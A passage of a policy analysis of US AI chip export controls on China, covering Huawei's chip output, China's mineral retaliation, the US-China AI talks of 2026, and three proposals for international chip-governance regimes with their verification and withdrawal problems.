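| Ascend 970 | Huawei | Late 2028 (planned) | 32,000 |

On this schedule, Huawei would match the H100 five years after that chip's release, and would still trail the B200 four years after the B200's release. The Ascend 950 is slower by this measure than its predecessor, although Huawei gave it faster links to other chips. Software is a further problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

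Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that China was nevertheless growing more confident about self-reliance. The controls seem to have strengthened China's chip industry while limiting what it can make. A ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, but bans on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what Huawei can sell them. The second premise therefore applies mainly to the control on finished chips.

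### A second supplier

A buyer whom the United States refuses can still benefit from a chip that is weaker than the best. The 910C has 79% of the H100's TPP, which is well over twice the level at which a chip always needs an American licence. For Iran, an imported 910C would be much better than anything it could lawfully buy from Nvidia.

Huawei would not need much spare capacity either. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Together, they would have the arithmetic power of about 470,000 H100s, or roughly 5% of what the world added in 2025. The $20 million training run considered earlier would take about 4,700 of these Huawei chips, less than 1% of the planned output.

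So far, there is little sign of such exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older chip to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not reached a deal. No large sale of Huawei's AI chips to Russia, Iran or North Korea is known, though neither side would have reason to announce one.

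Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can make, so every chip it exports leaves fewer for them. This shortage limits exports, but will do so less as output grows. American pressure on customers may also limit them. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. China's Commerce Ministry replied that companies that helped carry out the American measure might break Chinese law. A Malaysian data centre could thus face legal trouble with America for using the chips and with China for refusing them.

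Chinese companies were also willing to supply sanctioned states before the United States restricted AI chips, so targeting China did not create that willingness. In 2017, ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. Targeting China may give Huawei more to sell, but the machine and memory controls, which the United States also aims at China, reduce the number of chips that could reach Iran. The third premise describes a serious future risk, but the evidence up to December 2026 does not yet confirm it.

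### Nonproliferation or trade policy

China has tried to persuade other governments that the controls are protectionism. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the chip controls broke its rules against treating members differently and restricting exports. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to judge matters of national security. No panel has ruled on the complaint, and either side could block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019.

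The legal basis for export controls under WTO rules depends partly on which country they target. Members may restrict trade to carry out their peacekeeping duties under the UN Charter, which covers the Security Council's ban on selling computers to North Korea. The Security Council has not banned such sales to China, so the United States has to rely on a broader exception for its own essential security interests. WTO panels rejected the American use of that exception in a dispute over steel tariffs in December 2022.

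A year before the WTO complaint, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. It expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. About 75 countries voted for it and about 55 against. The United States and most of its allies opposed it because they feared it would undermine the existing suppliers' groups. The resolution was not binding and came before the AI chip controls, but it shows that China could already find more support than opposition for the idea that export controls hold back poorer countries.

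Some of Washington's actions support critics who say its export controls are negotiable. It agreed to allow sales of the H20 and the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds, which is hard to explain if the chips are too dangerous to sell. It also suspended one of its blacklisting rules as part of a trade truce. The Korea Times notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions on China before meeting Xi. However, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept national security export controls out of the September trade talks, which is consistent with treating them as non-negotiable.

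Allies have cooperated despite their doubts, as the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines show, but they resist when Washington tries to decide for them. The Dutch foreign minister repeated his country's objection to a tougher American law on these machines around the time he met his Chinese counterpart in Beijing in 2026, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's report *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The two ministers' joint statement supported international rules on military AI and continued dialogue on export controls. The fourth premise is right about the way many governments see the controls. Its prediction that they will help less is most accurate for governments with little to lose, because those that need American chips or machines have mostly cooperated.

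### Mineral controls

China can retaliate as well as withhold cooperation. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

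In April 2025 China added export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in many high-performance magnets. In October it claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. This claim rested on much the same reasoning as the American foreign direct product rule, which China had long condemned. Under the October rules, China would have individually reviewed applications to export rare earths for the most advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

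Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in late October 2025, and the following month China suspended its newest rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has extended the pause on the ban to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licence requirements and a ban on sales to American military users remained in force.

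The ban on military users mirrors American policy, since it names a rival and applies regardless of what the minerals are for. By restricting minerals, China can also make the chip controls harmful to the United States without leading in AI chips. In 2025 its export controls helped force Washington to back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

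### The case for singling out China

Defenders of the controls argue first that China has the engineers, power stations and money to use 100,000 chips, and a large army that wants AI. No terrorist group could install that many, so a licence that keeps them from one prevents nothing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Chinese policy also encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military, so an American seller can't rely on a customer's promise to use chips only for civilian purposes.

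It is also easier to check where a company has its headquarters than what it intends. A data centre can look up a Shenzhen seed company's parent company in an afternoon. To learn whether the seed company was using the chips to design rice or guide drones, the data centre would have to read the company's code, which it has promised not to do. A rule that names a country covers many harmless customers, but suppliers can apply it before a contract starts.

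The controls can affect a large part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times. If the United States stopped both and China could replace neither, China would have only about 60% of the advanced computing power it would otherwise have had. China would replace some of the loss, and enforcement will be imperfect, but no control on terrorists or North Korea could have an effect of that size.

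Defenders of the controls answer the fear of a second supplier by arguing that Huawei is too far behind to matter soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips, according to AsiaOne. Huawei's published plans support his claim for individual chips. Bessent also argued that American developers needed to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

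Bessent also argues that the US lead in AI makes China willing to negotiate. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the United States could hold useful talks on AI with China "because we are in the lead", and that he did not think the talks would happen if China had the same lead (Avcioglu, 2026).

The idea that a lead in AI brings the other side to negotiate is hard to test, because the United States has led throughout. Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China had by then signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and put forward its own plan for governing AI, so it evidently had reasons to talk besides a wish to catch up. Mineral controls are a better test, since China leads there, and its dominance helped bring Washington to a truce. A lead can therefore produce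 negotiations, but in 2025 the United States was bargaining to get China's mineral restrictions lifted, and it offered China no relief on minerals. Washington has kept chip controls out of the AI talks, so it isn't using its lead where it would be most useful, which is to trade relief from those controls for Chinese concessions.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China came closest to the aim of a global regime at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". AsiaOne reported that officials were worried at the time that terrorists or criminals might use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system. Bessent also described putting "US best practices, US values" on AI models and then rolling them out to the world, which gave China a smaller role than the word "protocol"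 suggests.

On 20 September, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines were excluded, although these were what Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's Commerce Ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI and placed it within their trade talks (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*), which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from tariffs.

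Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government mentioned terrorists, criminals or chips in its sentences on the dialogue, so the purpose Bessent described in May was no longer explicit.

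On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to cover how to test advanced models before their release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued the remote access rule, which Bessent's department had helped to write. Head Topics quotes people familiar with the discussions as saying that the incident channel had still not started working by then.

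China responded on 17 November. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", a Chinese term for applying one's own law abroad. But China did not carry out the threat that month, and on 24 November it extended the pause on its minerals ban. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that Beijing kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. Chinese officials may also be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

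The Shenzhen summit produced friendly statements but little in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not specifically mention military systems. According to NDTV, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI and on drug control. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

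The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but no agreement from it is known. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Cooperating against third parties while one restricts the other

The United States has cooperated on export controls before with a country whose own imports it was restricting. In 1975 the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group with the United States and five other countries, even though CoCom was refusing it Western computers. This was possible because the two arrangements covered different goods. The Soviet Union built its own reactors and did not need to import what the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled, so it only had to agree not to sell those goods carelessly.

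The United States would be asking China to help keep AI chips from Iran while refusing to sell the same chips to China. The comparison would fit better if China became a major exporter. China would then have its own chips to license, and the two countries could agree on which buyers both should refuse without settling what the United States sells to China.

Cooperation between China and the United States on illegal drugs is a more recent test. China suspended it in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. China had also complained that the United States had put a Chinese police laboratory on the Entity List. Cooperation resumed in November 2023, and BIS took the laboratory off the list. In late 2025 China promised to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the United States halved a tariff it had imposed over the drug. The two rivals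 were able to cooperate, but China could stop cooperating over an unrelated dispute and get something in return for resuming. It could put the same pressure on a chip regime that relied on its help.

Some tasks would put little strain on relations between the United States and China. Each government could warn the other about an AI-assisted attack in progress, or ask its own developers to close accounts belonging to Islamic State. China could license exports of Huawei's chips and refuse sales to North Korea, as UN sanctions already require. None of these steps would reveal where Chinese companies get their American chips.

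Customer records are much harder to share. Suppose a Chinese cloud company notices that a client in Dubai seems to be buying computing power for Iran. The company's records might also show that it bought its servers from a smuggler. American investigators would want to follow up both discoveries, so the Chinese government has good reason to withhold both. Washington could promise to use such records only against terrorists and states under UN sanctions, but its officials would then have to ignore evidence of the sales to China that they spend most of their time trying to stop.

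## Proposals for rules that apply to every country

American chip controls depend heavily on lists of countries. Several proposals rely instead on conditions that any government, including China's, could in principle accept, or on interests it could share. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify each country's AI regulation, and that certified countries deny AI products and chips to the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers share an interest in keeping chips, like uranium, from terrorists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which governments would register AI chips and monitor their use.

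| | Trager and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Any country whose AI regulation passes an audit | Not specified | Any country, under a council that starts with the US and China |
| Main condition | License large models, their developers and data centres | License chip sales and keep track of the chips | Keep all but the smallest groups of chips in monitored sites, and obey limits on training |
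| Who checks | National regulators, with an international body auditing them | National export control officers | International inspectors, and American and Chinese intelligence |
| What participants gain | Trade in AI products and possibly chips | Protection from terrorists and small hostile states | Chips, and continued use of existing AI |
| What outsiders face | Loss of that trade | No chips for "rogue actors" | Refusal of chips by default, then sanctions |

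### Certifying countries

The certifying body, the International AI Organization, would work much like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each country supervises its airlines. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the United States can ban airlines from a country that does not meet ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet those standards. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to pass the audit.

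For AI, Trager and colleagues describe a similar sequence:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The organisation audits the law and the regulator, and decides whether to certify the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

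The suggested standards would require each country to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. At the rental price used earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $1.8 million, so the rule would cover many models far smaller than the leading ones. A licensed data centre would have to account for every advanced chip it bought, turn away developers without a licence, and report customers who trained leading models.

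These standards do not depend on the customer's nationality. The American remote access rule would not stop a rich man in Zurich, but under this design he would need a developer's licence and have to describe his data and training methods to a regulator before he began training.

A small country could avoid the cost of building a technical agency by asking the organisation to monitor its companies directly. It would then only have to punish those that broke the rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few large states could also start without waiting for everyone else and use their trade rules to get others to join.

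International agreements often fail because each member would rather let others punish violations. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified one would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that if a very large market left, the others might drop this condition rather than stop trading with that market, and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse.

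The import ban would be much harder to apply than the chip ban. A customs officer could at least recognise a server full of AI chips, but could not tell by looking at a chair whether a furniture maker in Vietnam had designed it with the help of a model from an uncertified country.

A general standard has a legal advantage over a rule that names a rival country. World Trade Organization rules let members restrict trade to protect life and health, provided the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily and no less restrictive measure would work. Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test if the controls were effective.

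The precedents are encouraging but hard to interpret. There were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to found ICAO, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of the improvement. The Financial Action Task Force reports that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

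### Chips treated like enriched uranium

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper is mainly about deterrence between great powers. They expect these powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Terrorists and small "pariah states" are less predictable, so the three want to limit what these groups can do instead of relying on threats.

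The proposal for chips builds on existing export controls. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Sellers with a good record might not need one, but would have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres more often, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Officials would also supervise the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap and sell it. The chips' built-in software could switch them off if they left an approved area or went too long without a fresh authorisation.

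Hendrycks and colleagues support the comparison with uranium by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Unlike uranium, however, a model can be downloaded, so a group that cannot train a leading model may still be able to get one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate measures to protect models from theft and misuse.

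The chip proposal needs no new organisation, so a government could start quickly, but it does not specify what rivals would promise each other. According to the proposal, all nations want to keep AI from terrorists, yet its example of diversion is a company in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. The two positions are compatible if the United States keeps its controls on China and cooperates with China only against smaller buyers. Even then, Beijing would be reluctant to share customer records, for the reasons described earlier.

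### A register of chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, so it goes well beyond export control. Its rules on chips could nevertheless serve a narrower regime:

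- Within 120 days, each member would find every group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site.
- It would register the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.
- It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body.
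- Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and supervise the destruction of old ones.

Members would also have to show what the chips were doing. Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and records of network traffic, or rerun part of a job to see whether the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would let a site run a finished model but not train a large one. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

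According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably find undeclared sites with around 10,000 H100s and might find sites with 1,000, but sites with fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. A small terrorist group would need only a single server to run a published model, which is below the 16-chip limit, so even this strict design would miss it.

By default, treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which would affect phones and many other ordinary products. Companies in non-member countries could still rent chips at monitored sites in member states, although members could end this too under the proposal.

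Work published in 2026 has focused on whether such checks are technically possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes an agreement's rules, the institution that applies them and the technical means of verification, but examines only the last. It leaves aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main obstacles to an agreement among rivals.

### The nuclear bargain

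Supporters of an international chip agreement often model it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement based on the NPT, with an AI agency based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and other members promise to help them get it. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may not pass their weapons on and promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

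If a member country buys a reactor, it declares the fuel to the IAEA. Inspectors count the fuel, seal the containers and install cameras. If fuel is missing and the country cannot explain why, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

In the equivalent bargain for computing power, a country would declare its data centres, admit inspectors, make its cloud companies check their customers and stop chips from going to outsiders. In return, suppliers would have to sell it chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made a small version of this exchange by doubling a country's chip cap in return for security assurances.

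The three designs differ most in what they offer buyers. Scher and colleagues' design is closest to the nuclear bargain, because members could normally expect approval to buy chips from each other. Under Trager and colleagues' design, certification would be necessary but probably not sufficient to buy chips, so a country could pass every audit and still be refused for political reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues offer buyers only the existing chance of a licence.

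The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Few businesses handle nuclear material, whereas AI chips are a mass commercial product. Most of the chips are in large data centres, but if only 1% of the world's AI computing power were in groups of 100 H100s, inspectors would have about 1,500 small sites to visit, twice the IAEA's total.

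Harmful uses of AI chips are also much harder to recognise than harmful uses of nuclear material. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, whereas a weapon typically needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is helping a hospital find flaws in its software or helping a criminal find them. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether they are using an existing one for a dangerous purpose. The nuclear model therefore suits a limit on large training runs better than a ban on particular users.

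The leading powers also agree less about AI than they did about the spread of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues point out that these countries, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, have diverging interests in AI regulation, though they all want to prevent catastrophes and keep smaller groups from threatening them.

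### China as a co-supplier

If China made enough AI chips to export them, a worldwide regime would need it to refuse the same buyers as everyone else.

If China were certified, it would run its own inspections and would have to stop Huawei from selling to uncertified countries. In return, Chinese companies could sell AI products in every certified market. But certification would not guarantee China access to chips. The United States could still refuse to sell them, even though China would have to restrict its own exports. The suggested licences would also let regulators restrict the copying and retraining of models, which could prevent Chinese developers from publishing their best ones. The proposal also doesn't cover military AI, which is one of the main reasons the United States controls sales to China.

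The uranium approach would require less of China. China would have to license its own exports and keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which it has some reason to do anyway. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose nothing for China in exchange, and the US and China would probably disagree about whether Iran and some other states count as hostile.

The draft treaty would give China the most. China and the United States would be the first members of its governing council, where each would have a veto, and they could normally buy each other's chips, which would largely end American chip controls on China. Every sale of chipmaking machines, however, would need the council's unanimous approval. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of ASML's best machines to China, but China could also block a sale of the same machines to a factory in Arizona. The US Congress seems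 very unlikely to accept that, since it is considering a law to further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

### A neutral country that hosts data centres for everyone

Suppose a neutral country has 20,000 H100s and rents them to an American bank, a Chinese online shop and a company in Dubai that is secretly buying for Iran.

Under certification, the host country could serve the bank and the shop on the same terms, which would suit it much better than the American remote access rule. It would have to make its data centres turn away any developer without a licence. It would catch the Dubai company only if its regulator checked carefully enough who owned the business and what it was for. A host that earned a lot from such customers might prefer a weak regulator, so international auditors would have to test real cases as well as read the law.

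The chip measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly concern where chips are, so they would not expose the Dubai company. Hendrycks and colleagues list checks on customer information among the problems that governments will have to keep working on, but their chip proposal does not explain how a neutral host would carry out those checks.

The draft treaty limits training, whoever the customer is, and allows most uses of existing models. International inspectors would monitor what the chips are used for. They would stop the Dubai company from training a large new model, but not necessarily from running an existing one for Iran's hackers. A regime meant to keep computing power from particular users would have to add identity checks to the treaty's rules.

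### Joining, buying chips and leaving

A state might accept every condition, import as many chips as it could and then withdraw. The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor that the IAEA had once monitored.

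Suppose a state with 50,000 H100s in a single cluster leaves a chip regime. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 days and Grok 4's in less than ten months. The other members could refuse to sell the state more chips, but that would have little effect until its existing ones became outdated.

The only penalty under certification is the loss of trade. That might deter a country that sells AI products abroad, but not a sanctioned state with little trade to lose. Certification would not require suppliers to sell any particular number of chips, so a cautious supplier could sell to new members in small batches.

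Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger answer, at least in theory. If each chip needed a new authorisation every month, for example, the supplier could stop issuing them when the state left the regime, and the cluster would shut down within weeks. But the state would still have the chips and could try to break the lock, and the paper does not claim perfect security. An honest member would also worry that the supplier might withhold authorisation during a trade dispute. The paper mentions joint off-switches as a way to stabilise relations between great powers, and a similar arrangement might reassure buyers if no government could use it alone.

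Scher and colleagues propose several defences against a state leaving the treaty. They treat chips more leniently than the machines that make them, because chips last only a few years, while a state that left with a working factory could keep making more. The council would consider the risk of withdrawal before approving any sale of machines, and could limit the world's annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. Members would keep their chips in a small number of known places, which others could watch and, as a last resort, disable. The treaty also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely.

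The proposal acknowledges that keeping AI chips leaves little time to react if a country breaks away. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more, but the world would lose all the chips' lawful uses. The proposal would keep the chips and rely on monitoring and other countries' willingness to intervene. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that this willingness is less certain than the monitoring.

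### Will great powers accept inspection?

Inspectors who understand a leading developer's work could pass its secrets to a rival. Trager and colleagues would reduce this danger by having national regulators inspect their own countries' companies, so American officials would visit OpenAI and Chinese officials would visit DeepSeek. The international body would see only how well the regulators worked. It could also copy the IAEA, which encourages governments to share intelligence by letting only a few staff see it and punishing leaks.

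This protects secrets but gives a rival little reason to trust the results. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections to lift inspections and said people would have less confidence in a lift if the sign said the owner of the house had inspected it. They use the remark to explain why small countries might want international monitoring, but it applies at least as well to the United States and China.

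The draft treaty demands much more openness. Before a training run above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Its authors point to the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear forces and share data from missile tests. They would allow less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites but concede that this could look unfair.

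An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's unanimous approval, so either of the two powers could block an inspection on its own territory. That makes the treaty easier for them to sign, but each would have to rely on spies and informants to detect the violations it fears most. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing any secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspecting system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that others could misuse verification methods, and that research on these methods could help people avoid detection.

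### Do the leaders keep their advantage?

India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1960s, objecting that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but denies them to everyone else. A chip regime could create a similar division between countries that make or own most of the chips and those that have to ask for them.

Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI companies seats on the board, and have the organisation help them share in the technology's benefits. Some seats would go to the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as at the IAEA, but these could pass to other countries as they caught up. The proposal would give poorer countries a say in decisions, but not the chips or electricity they would need to catch up.

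Scher and colleagues reply that their council reflects who already holds power, and that it could admit more members. They also expect the United States to give up its lead, since it would have to stop training larger models. But companies could keep running the models they already had, including many trained above the new limit, while newcomers could not train models to match them. Published models would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to remove it. The third part of their strategy is about how states can compete, and includes making more chips at home.

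### Would an agreement come too late?

Chips and capable models are already widespread, and treaties often take years. Trager and colleagues answer that governments can move quickly when they want to. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Trager and colleagues hoped that countries could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit, and noted that the organisation would not need a treaty. But the aviation convention did not take effect until 1947, and three years after the AI proposal, no such organisation exists.

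Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their draft soon. They want a text ready in case leaders become more worried, and suggest starting with less demanding steps to build trust and share information. Delay would still weaken the agreement, because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall about 27-fold over three years to have the same effect. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which would be far more controversial than registering chips.

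The technology for remote checks may not be ready in time either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals require tools that governments cannot yet rely on, such as chips that measure their own use and proofs that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand attacks by a capable state. Until then, the treaty they propose would depend on inspectors at the data centres, who would need the host government's permission to stay.
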